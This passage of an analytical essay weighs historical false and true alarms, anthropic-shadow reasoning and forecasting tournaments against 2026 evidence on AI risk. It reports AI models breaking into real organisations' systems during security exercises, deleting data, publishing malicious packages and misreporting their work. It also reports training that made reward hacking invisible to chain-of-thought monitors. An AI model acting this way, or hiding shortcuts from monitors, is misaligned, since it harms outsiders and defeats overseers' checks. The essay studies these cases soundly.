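| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Paul Berg and other biologists: altered microbes could spread disease | A plausible mechanism, no cases | Scientists paused, set safety rules and later relaxed them; no known epidemic | Probably not; fairly sure |
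| CFC gases, 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland: loss of the ozone layer | Laboratory chemistry | An ozone hole over Antarctica, then a ban | Yes; almost certain |
| Saccharin, 1977 | US regulators: bladder cancer | Tumours in rats | The mechanism does not seem to work in people | No; fairly sure |
| Year 2000 bug, 1990s | Programmers: computers will misread the date and fail | Flaws visible in the code | Huge repairs, few serious failures | Disputed |
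| MMR vaccine, 1998 | Andrew Wakefield and colleagues: a possible link to autism | 12 children | Large studies found no link | No; almost certain |
| Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | Two men who sued in Hawaii: a black hole will swallow the Earth | Speculative physics | The collider has run for years | No; certain |

Four of the fourteen warnings were clearly right, or five if the year 2000 bug counts. A narrower class contains only warnings from specialists about their own field that described a mechanism others could test. These are the warnings about asbestos, leaded petrol, the atomic bomb, recombinant DNA, CFCs, saccharin and the year 2000 bug. A third class contains only warnings that everyone might die.

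| Class | Warnings | Right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any public or expert fear | 14 | 4 or 5 | 29–36% |
| Specialists with a testable mechanism | 7 | 3 or 4 | 43–57% |
| Human extinction | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The boundaries of the middle category are debatable. Ehrlich was a biologist but specialised in butterflies, and Wakefield was a doctor who studied the gut. Including both lowers the share to between 33% and 44%. Choosing different famous cases could change it much more, so Mazur's figure deserves more weight.

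The zero in the last row is almost useless as a base rate. The Jeffreys prior, applied to warnings instead of centuries, would put the chance that the next extinction warning is right at 1 in 6. Adding fifty religious prophecies of the end of the world would lower it to about 1 in 100. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the first rests on only two cases and the second adds prophecies that have nothing in common with a physicist's calculation. Warnings that nuclear war could end humanity don't belong in the row, because they describe what would follow a war that has not happened.

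Calculating any of the three shares also means treating each warning as a firm prediction, although Teller and Berg each raised a possibility. If seven specialists each give a 40% chance of a serious harm and three of those harms occur, the specialists were well calibrated, even though the other four harms did not occur.

### Harms that people prevented

A successful warning can later look like a false alarm, as happened with the ozone layer. In 1974, the chemists Molina and Rowland argued that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Manufacturers disputed this for years. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol,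 which led to a phase-out of CFCs. Few people suffered noticeable harm, and one of the books Hansen and Tickner consulted listed ozone depletion as a false alarm.

Serious harm would probably have followed without the remedy, because part of the damage appeared before it took effect and scientists have tested every step of the chemistry. In 2009, NASA researchers simulated a world that had kept increasing its use of CFCs and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have vanished by 2065.

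The year 2000 bug is harder to judge. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 little happened. According to edie, the European Environment Agency named the bug as a possible example of needless precaution to study later.

Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy spent far less than the United States or Britain and also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries relied less on old computers and benefited from software that American companies had already fixed. Both points are fair, so it is unclear how much of the spending was necessary.

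The faults that repairs missed show that the Y2K bug was real. A computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. A US system for processing spy-satellite data failed for several hours. Programmers could also reproduce failures by setting a computer's clock forward. The warning that many systems would malfunction was therefore right, though the popular fear that planes would fall from the sky was almost certainly wrong. It is still unclear whether unrepaired computers would have caused harm comparable to the cost of the repairs.

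However, not every predicted disaster that failed to arrive was averted. Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs". His defenders can point to the Green Revolution, the new crop varieties that greatly raised harvests in Asia, but a rescue by better farming contradicts his prediction. If the safety rules for recombinant DNA had been holding back an epidemic, one should have followed when scientists relaxed them, and none did.

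### Disasters that nobody could record

A count of past disasters also can't include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Any society that looks back will find that no warning of human extinction has come true, whether or not such warnings are usually sound.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies this idea to the asteroid that struck the Earth about 65 million years ago. The asteroid was between 10 and 20 kilometres across, and only a fairly narrow range of sizes could have led to the evolution of humans. People therefore can't treat the impacts in the Earth's past as a fair sample of what asteroids do to planets.

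A toy model shows how large the error can be. Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of a great catastrophe, and intelligent life appears on every planet that escapes but on only 10% of those that don't. Of the 550 planets with observers, 500 had no catastrophe and 50 did. The observers therefore find a past catastrophe on 9% of inhabited planets, although the true risk was 50%. The 2007 paper calls the ratio of the true risk to the observed rate, here 5.5, the anthropic overconfidence parameter. The ratio grows as the catastrophe comes closer to killing everyone.

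In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a paper cited in EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow*. "Anthropic" here refers to the fact that people can only observe a world in which they exist.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the effect biases estimates of risk. The same toy model helps to explain how that could be. Suppose observers on a planet with no past catastrophe want to know whether the risk was 50% or 5%:

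- If they compare only inhabited planets, their clean record is hardly any help. About 91% of inhabited planets have one if the risk is 50%, and 99% do if it is 5%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.09 in favour of the lower risk.
- But their existence is evidence too. Out of 1,000 planets, 550 are inhabited if the risk is 50%, and 955 if it is 5%, a ratio of 1.74.
- Multiplying the two gives 1.9. That is also the ratio they would have found by reading the record naively, since 950 planets escape if the risk is 5% and 500 if it is 50%.

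The anthropic shadow disappears if people may count their own existence as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie gave a well-known argument that they may. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. Other philosophers take the observer's existence as given, and on their view the shadow remains.

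The dispute is only about how much humanity's record of survival should reassure people. On either view, that record is not evidence that extinction is likely. Even the reassuring view offers little comfort about a new technology such as AI, because 300,000 years of survival before it existed don't show whether people can survive it.

Sometimes researchers can avoid the problem by finding evidence that doesn't depend on anybody's survival. Cosmic rays have always struck the Earth with more energy than the Large Hadron Collider can produce, without destroying it, but people would not be here if the Earth had been destroyed. So the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano also looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense stars that black holes would have consumed if cosmic rays could create dangerous ones. Many of these stars are extremely old, and no human life depended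 on their survival.

Near misses also help, because people usually survive to report them. On 3 June 1980, a faulty circuit at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, sent false warnings of an attack to two command posts. Bomber crews started their engines and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific, according to The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War*. Three days later, a deliberate attempt to reproduce the fault set off similar events. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated, stressed that staff had needed only a few minutes to establish that there was no attack.

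To estimate risk from near misses, someone has to judge how likely each one was to end in disaster. Ten false alerts, each with a 2% chance of starting a war, would carry a total risk of about 18%. If each had a 0.1% chance, the total would be about 1%. The alerts show that the danger was real and that the safeguards worked ten times, but we can't tell from the record which figure is closer to the truth.

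### "They were wrong before"

Some critics reject warnings about AI because earlier predictions of doom failed. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. His examples include predictions in the 1960s and 1970s of an age of famine and a population too large for the Earth to sustain. He makes an exception for nuclear war, which he accepts as a real existential threat.

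One of Lewis's examples of a false alarm is a commentator's 2019 warning of a pandemic that would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths. Lewis answers that COVID-19 killed 7 million people over three years, but that figure counts only the deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million more deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021 alone, and other estimates are higher. The prediction may have been too gloomy, but it was close enough that it hardly belongs on a list of imaginary catastrophes.

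Scott Alexander criticises the general argument in an Astral Codex Ten essay about the "coffeepocalypse", his name for the claim that AI will prove safe because people once feared coffee and it proved safe. He answers that people have also worried too little about dangers such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. A list of failed alarms is useful only if we know that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts that anybody has shown this. He raises the same objection to appeals to bias, since people may tend to worry too much about novelties but also to ignore problems that are frightening or expensive to fix.

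How an example was chosen also matters. Suppose someone is unsure whether 10% or 60% of warnings are right. A warning picked at random is 2.25 times as likely to be false if the rate is 10% (0.9 against 0.4), so finding that it was false is useful evidence. But a critic who goes looking for a false alarm will find one at either rate, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Alexander admits that his own side makes the same mistake. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but that was already well known.

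The alarm about coffee had some basis. Kings feared coffee houses because their subjects met there to plot, and Alexander notes that coffee-house politics did contribute to revolutions in England and France. Many other ridiculed warnings came true in the way that mattered to the people who gave them, and later generations call them mistaken partly because they don't miss what was lost. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates objects that writing will weaken memory, and few people today can recite an epic poem. The composer John Philip Sousa feared that recorded music would discourage people from singing and playing, and families probably do make less music at home than they did in 1900.

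These cases undermine the claim that pessimists are always wrong, but they do little to support fears of catastrophe. Being right that people would sing less does not show skill at predicting mass death. Sceptics can fairly add that every dated prophecy of the end of the world has failed, though most of those relied on scripture or numerology. Victorians feared that trains and electricity would cause madness, crashes and electrocution, but the familiar claim that people thought these technologies would end the world seems to be a myth. So the history of technology contains plenty of warnings about ordinary harm, some right and some wrong, but hardly any serious warnings of extinction to compare with those about AI.

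### A starting probability

By Mazur's count, 58% of warnings identified a real hazard, but many real hazards are small. The useful starting point for AI is the probability that a specialist's warning of *serious* harm is right. Harm is serious here if it is as large as a major harm event, even if it is spread over years.

By a rough count, about ten of the 28 risks that Hansen and Tickner call real are that large, including air pollution, radon and second-hand smoke. If a third of Mazur's valid warnings also concern risks that large, the rate falls from 58% to about 19%. Including forgotten warnings would lower it further, to about 5% if three out of four specialist warnings never attract national attention and all of those are wrong. Only the 58% comes from a systematic count, and the assumption that every forgotten warning was wrong is deliberately harsh. Still, 5% and 20% are reasonable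 low and high starting points, and someone who trusts the small class of specialists in the table of fourteen alarms could defend a higher figure.

The source of a warning also affects how much it should count. The makers of asbestos and leaded petrol denied the danger, whereas executives and scientists at leading AI companies warn about their own products. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that such warnings serve as marketing, because a technology that could destroy civilization must be powerful and therefore valuable. If a company would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way. This reasoning does not apply to warnings from specialists with nothing to sell. Teller and Berg also warned about their own work, and in both cases colleagues investigated and found the danger absent or much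 smaller than feared.

Past alarms cannot provide a comparable starting point for estimating the risk of human extinction, because too few of them were serious warnings of extinction and nobody would have survived to record one that came true. Estimates of this risk have to rest on arguments about how AI could cause extinction and on evidence about AI systems.

For serious harm, the choice between the two starting points makes a large difference. If the evidence about AI were ten times as probable when AI will do serious harm as when it won't, a starting probability of 5% (odds of 1 to 19) would rise to 34%, and one of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) would rise to 71%.

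## Weighing the evidence about AI itself

The only way to judge whether the evidence about AI has a likelihood ratio of ten is to ask how probable each piece of evidence would be if the danger were large, and how probable if it were small. The danger counts as large here if AI will do serious harm, or would do so if nobody acted.

### Signs that separate a warning from a panic

Five features should be more common among warranted warnings than among panics. The first is a mechanism, a chain of causes from the technology to the harm that other people can test link by link. The ozone warning had one, while the doctors who feared railway madness had little more than a guess that jolting caused it. The second is a demonstration of the harmful behaviour under controlled conditions. The other three are warnings from the people who build the technology, incidents of the predicted kind outside the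 laboratory, and failed attempts by experts to refute the warning.

All five can also appear when the danger is small. Researchers who look hard for bad behaviour usually find some, and any technology in wide use has accidents. The invented probabilities below show how the comparison works.

| Sign | Probability if the danger is large | Probability if it is small | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
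| A mechanism that others can test | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| Demonstrations in controlled tests | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Warnings from the builders | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Incidents of the predicted kind | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Failed attempts at refutation | 80% | 40% | 2 |

The absence of a sign can be stronger evidence than its presence. With these figures, a testable mechanism would be missing 10% of the time if the danger is large and 55% of the time if it is small. The ratio is about 0.18, so the lack of a mechanism would lower a 20% starting probability of large danger to about 4%.

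Surviving criticism is stronger evidence for a warning when critics would probably have exposed it if it were mistaken. Some warnings can be checked directly. Edward Teller's colleagues, for example, could calculate whether an atomic blast would ignite the atmosphere. Suppose critics expose 80% of mistaken warnings of this kind and never reject a sound one. A sound warning is then five times as likely to survive as a mistaken one, a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2. Critics have less chance of exposing a mistaken warning when it is vague, as "AI could turn against us" is. If they could expose only 10% of mistaken vague warnings, the ratio would be 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

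Two ways AI could cause harm are specific enough to test. First, developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, so a system also gets the reward when it succeeds in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking can cause more damage when a system can do more on its own and its work is harder to check. Second, people can use a capable system to attack others more easily, even if the system itself doesn't misbehave.

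### Models that entered real systems

The best-documented incidents of 2026 bear on the first mechanism. In September, Claude's developer, Anthropic, published an assessment of four security exercises in which its models had broken into other organisations' computers. The company had instructed the models to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

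The models behaved differently once online:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used access gained from one of them to reach a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
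- An internal research model entered outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real. In most reruns it carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, when Anthropic had found three of these cases, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual results from the incident, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning,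 in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

A sceptic can point out that people had asked the models to hack something, removed the usual safeguards and left the connection open. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

That search is less reassuring than it sounds, because very few of those transcripts would have put a model in a comparable position. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation, the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. So the incidents were rare mainly because models seldom faced that situation. The lower rate suggests that better training helps, although the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the exercise was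 simulated, which was true this time.

Other companies had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached internal systems during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Meta reported comparable behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, two of them by an OpenAI model and most of the rest by Mythos 5. A connection left open by mistake can't explain Mythos 5's actions, because the institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

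Reward hacking would lead us to expect incidents like these, and they would be less likely if developers could reliably train models to stay within bounds. They are much weaker evidence for the largest fears, that AI could wipe out or permanently disempower humanity. In the four cases it assessed, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. Most accounts of how such a catastrophe could happen require a system that pursues its own aims against human resistance. A reckless model that sticks to its exercise would be nearly as likely if no such system ever appeared. The same incident can therefore have a likelihood ratio well above 1 for a major harm event and close to 1 for extinction.

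### What tests catch and what they miss

Misbehaviour does less harm if developers find it before release. OpenAI did so in September 2026 and cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its work to users, according to *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the company had seen what it regarded as high levels of deception.

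The cancellation supports both sides. A leading developer with strong commercial reasons to get this right still trained a model that exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done. But a safeguard also worked. The developer found the fault in testing and kept the model off the market, as someone who expects little harm from AI would predict.

Anthropic's pre-release audits, by contrast, did not reveal misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one, but expects that other gaps remain.

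Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but this helps only while the reasoning is informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes how training can make it less informative. Google examined a small training run, unconnected to any released model, that had put pressure on the written reasoning itself. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggested reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

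If the shortcuts also became 26% more common, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. To someone reading the reasoning, the model would have appeared to be improving. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, which makes the training a likely cause. OpenAI researchers had reported a similar effect in March 2025, so the risk was already known when a second company ran into it.

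Even a model's complete reasoning can mislead. When Anthropic tested its monitoring tools on the incidents, those that block actions as they happen performed well. But a tool that reviews the reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated would have misled the tool as well.

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio's leadership, concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant ways. It also warned that models could increasingly tell tests from real use, which makes good test results less informative. The incidents that companies disclosed that summer do not contradict the conclusion about human control, and Google's result is another reason to worry about what tests miss.

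### Attacks that good practice would stop

The second mechanism, AI making attacks easier for people to carry out, already operates outside the laboratory. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had disrupted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025, in *Fortune*). A year later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

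Officials had predicted this. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months rather than years. On 3 November, the head of the NCSC forecast an unprecedented rise in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The June warning deserves more credit because, by the NCSC's later account, the rise had already begun by November, although officials had not yet recognised it.

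The agency described the attacks fairly calmly. They exploited no new weaknesses, the tools were easy to detect, and good security practice could prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. The attackers were just faster and more persistent, and their attacks cost less.

However, preventable attacks can still succeed, and AI could do a lot of damage just by making attacks cheaper. Suppose one organisation in five neglects basic security and falls to any attack, while good practice stops 95% of attacks on the others. Of 50 attacks a month, 12 would succeed. If AI let attackers launch 500 for the same money, 120 would succeed. If every organisation adopted good practice, that number would fall to 25, still about twice the original.

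A week after that calm assessment, the agency published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find. The result comes from a test network rather than a defended company, and it doesn't show that criminals can do the same. But it suggests that the November assessment's reassuring claim that attackers use only familiar weaknesses may not hold for long.

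### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered the best-developed sceptical reading in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control.

Their argument starts from the delay between inventing something and using it. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Fields where mistakes kill people adopt new tools even more slowly because they demand evidence first. Society therefore has time to notice problems and respond.

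They think the same caution makes runaway AI unlikely. A system that interpreted its instructions disastrously literally would fail at small jobs long before anybody gave it a large one. Companies have commercial reasons to keep control of their systems, and can do so in many ways besides giving the AI good values, such as limiting its access and monitoring its actions. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They would put the defences outside the model, in spam filters and software updates.

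Much of the 2026 evidence fits this reading. The NCSC recommended ordinary security practice. Isolating the test computers would have prevented all four incidents at Anthropic, as the company says. OpenAI found that one of its products was faulty and didn't sell it.

Other evidence fits this view badly. The argument that people will test a system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones holds only if the small jobs reveal the problem. Anthropic had audited its models and still left some of them working for between 10 and 34 hours on exercises where they attacked real organisations. Slow adoption also protects people less against criminals, who don't need a regulator's approval or a redesigned factory. A national agency reported a general rise in attacks little more than a year after the "first documented" one.

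The "normal" reading is also less reassuring about major harm than many who cite it suppose. Leaded petrol and asbestos were normal technologies in every sense that Narayanan and Kapoor intend, and they killed or injured enormous numbers of people while society took decades to respond. The reading is reassuring mainly about extinction and permanent disempowerment, and even there only conditionally. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. Both sides accepted that nobody has solved how to align AI with human intentions, and that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They disagree mostly about whether and when such AI will arrive.

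### Warnings that suit the companies

Another objection concerns who is giving the warnings. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making, argued in April 2026 that talk of extinction serves the AI industry. Such talk can make the industry's products sound powerful, and it can draw attention away from harms that companies are causing now, such as discrimination or the loss of privacy. It can also make the companies look indispensable, as the only people who understand AI well enough to control it. And it can justify strict licensing rules that only rich companies can afford to meet, which shuts out small rivals.

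Even a general slowdown might suit the leading AI companies, because they would keep their lead if everyone slowed down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined calls for a slower pace in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Statements like these are easy to make, so they deserve little weight. Actions that cost a company money are harder to fake. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until late August. It then cancelled a product update while, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Suppose a company that had found a real fault would cancel a release half the time, and a company that merely wanted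 to look careful would do so one time in ten. The cancellation then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of a real fault. But a real fault in one model is several steps away from serious harm to society, so the ratio in favour of such harm is much lower.

Anthropic's July account attributed the incidents largely to a mistaken set-up, and its more troubling diagnosis came two months later. A company that gained from frightening people would have published the troubling diagnosis first, so the order is also some evidence against the charge. Anthropic blames its haste, but a wish to protect its reputation would also explain the order. Companies have reasons to understate dangers as well as exaggerate them, and an outsider can't assume that these reasons cancel out.

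The most useful response is to look for evidence from bodies that don't profit from AI models, such as the AI Security Institute and the NCSC, although a security agency may gain influence and budget from a threat. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents independently. None of these bodies has shown that extinction is likely. On that question, the charge that warnings serve the industry's interests is still largely persuasive, because the most publicised warnings come from executives and there are no incidents to check them against.

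### The moral panic reading

Writers in the journals *AI & Society* and *AI and Ethics* also analysed fear of AI in 2026 as a moral panic. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made that term famous in 1972 with a study of how British newspapers, police and magistrates had treated scuffles between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, as a threat to the social order. In 1994, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda listed five marks of a moral panic: concern, hostility towards a supposed culprit, wide agreement, a reaction out of proportion to the threat, and sudden rises and falls.

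Fear of AI has some of these features. Concern is widespread, polls show broad agreement that development is too fast, and a few companies and their executives attract considerable hostility. The reading can explain why some stories spread and others don't. A machine that "escapes" makes a better headline than a hospital that has not updated its software, although harm may be more likely at the hospital.

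The fourth mark, disproportion, is the problem, because calling a reaction a panic requires already knowing that it is disproportionate, which is the matter in dispute. The sociologist P. A. J. Waddington raised this objection to the concept of moral panic in 1986. The other three marks, concern, agreement and hostility, would also be present if the danger were real, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1. Cohen himself later wrote that the label does not imply that the problem is imaginary.

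A better test is whether fear rises and falls with the headlines while the incidents stay the same, which would support the view that the concern is a panic. In 2026 some of the most important evidence came from transcripts, reruns and attack reports that would have existed whatever the newspapers printed. Media excitement may well distort how worried the public is, and about what, but it can't have produced the 80% rate in Anthropic's replication.

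### An illustrative update

Two people can accept all of this evidence and still choose different likelihood ratios for the claim that AI will do serious harm. A reader persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor might choose 2. On that view, the incidents happened under artificial conditions, known remedies would have stopped them, and accidents of this sort accompany every powerful technology. Another reader might choose 6, because several companies ran into the predicted behaviour, audits missed some of it, and criminals are already using the technology. The two ratios have these effects on the starting probabilities of 5% and 20%:

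| Starting probability | Starting odds | After a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 10% | 24% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 33% | 60% |

The table is useful mainly for locating disagreements, not for estimating the risk, because nobody has measured the ratios and the starting points are rough. Going from the lower starting point to the higher one multiplies the odds by 4.75, while going from a ratio of 2 to a ratio of 6 multiplies them by 3. Two people who argue about the latest incident may therefore disagree more about the history of past warnings.

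Both ratios are far below 18, the figure we get by multiplying together the ratios for the five invented signs. A ratio of 18 would raise a probability of 20% to 82%. But multiplying them is valid only if each sign is independent of the others once we know whether the danger is large or small, and they plainly aren't. The builders warn partly because of the demonstrations and incidents, and the incidents are largely accidental demonstrations.

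The four incidents at Anthropic are easy to overcount. They involved seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same target four times. Someone who gave each run a likelihood ratio of 2 would multiply the odds that the danger is large by 128. But all the runs took place in exercises from one supplier, with similar instructions and the same kind of misconfiguration. Suppose the first incident has a probability of 80% if the danger is large and 40% if it is small, a ratio of 2. After that, a second incident from the same faulty set-up might have probabilities of 95% and 90%, a ratio of only 1.06. Together, the two would multiply the odds by about 2.1 instead of 4. The incidents at OpenAI and the AI Security Institute add more evidence because they came from other set-ups, though Mythos 5 appears in the institute's results too.

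The choice of starting probability can lead to another double count. If someone starts at 20% or higher because specialists with a testable mechanism are often right, they have already counted the mechanism and have to leave it out of the likelihood ratio.

The calculation should also include the fact that AI has not yet caused a major harm event. If the danger is large but mostly in the future, the chance of seeing no such event so far might be 90%, compared with nearly 100% if the danger is small. The ratio of these chances, about 0.9, would lower the 60% in the table to about 57%. The reduction is small because the systems people fear most are only now coming into use. It will grow with each year that they are widely used without serious harm.

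## Reading forecasts of AI risk

Nobody has measured the likelihood ratios for the evidence about AI, but several groups have weighed that evidence and published probabilities. Their estimates of the worst outcomes this century range from about 0.1% to 25%, so people can cite an estimate whether they think present concern is excessive or inadequate. How much weight an estimate deserves depends on who gave it, what question they were answering and how their earlier forecasts turned out.

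### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The institute's full report lists 80 experts, 32 of them on AI, which leaves 89 superforecasters. Its later summary, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, instead gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters.

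Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers therefore paid for persuasive arguments, for accurate forecasts of intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, and for correct guesses about what other participants would say, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten. The two groups still ended far apart:

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
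|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups mostly agreed on questions where they could extrapolate from past records, such as global temperatures or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. Alexander notes that they disagreed about things that had never happened.

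Months of debate changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been using Bayes' rule to weigh the evidence. It is easier to explain if people look for confirmation of what they already think, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

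People who were good at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters in the top fifth on this skill put the chance of extinction from any cause at 0.4%, and those in the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The best predictors plausibly had the best understanding of the arguments of people who disagreed with them, which would be a reason to prefer their lower estimates.

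Another possible explanation is that people often assume others think roughly as they do. On that assumption, an expert who gives 30% will badly misjudge a group whose median is 6%, while an expert who gives 5% will look perceptive. The pattern would then appear even if nobody had understood anyone else's arguments. The pattern counts somewhat against the very highest estimates, but it can't help much in choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

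### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores. Four of the questions concerned AI progress, and on all four AI did better than most participants expected:

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
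|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, so this time the experts were further off.

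Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them near the third percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the present trend will continue". The institute explains that many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events, which did not happen. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast. The medians may have beaten the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

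The AI results do favour the experts, who gave what happened on each of the four questions between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. Because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, it is safer to count them as little more than one surprise, with a likelihood ratio of about 3. Treating them as independent would mean multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65. Someone who started out finding the two groups' views on the speed of AI progress equally credible should now favour the experts' view by about three to one.

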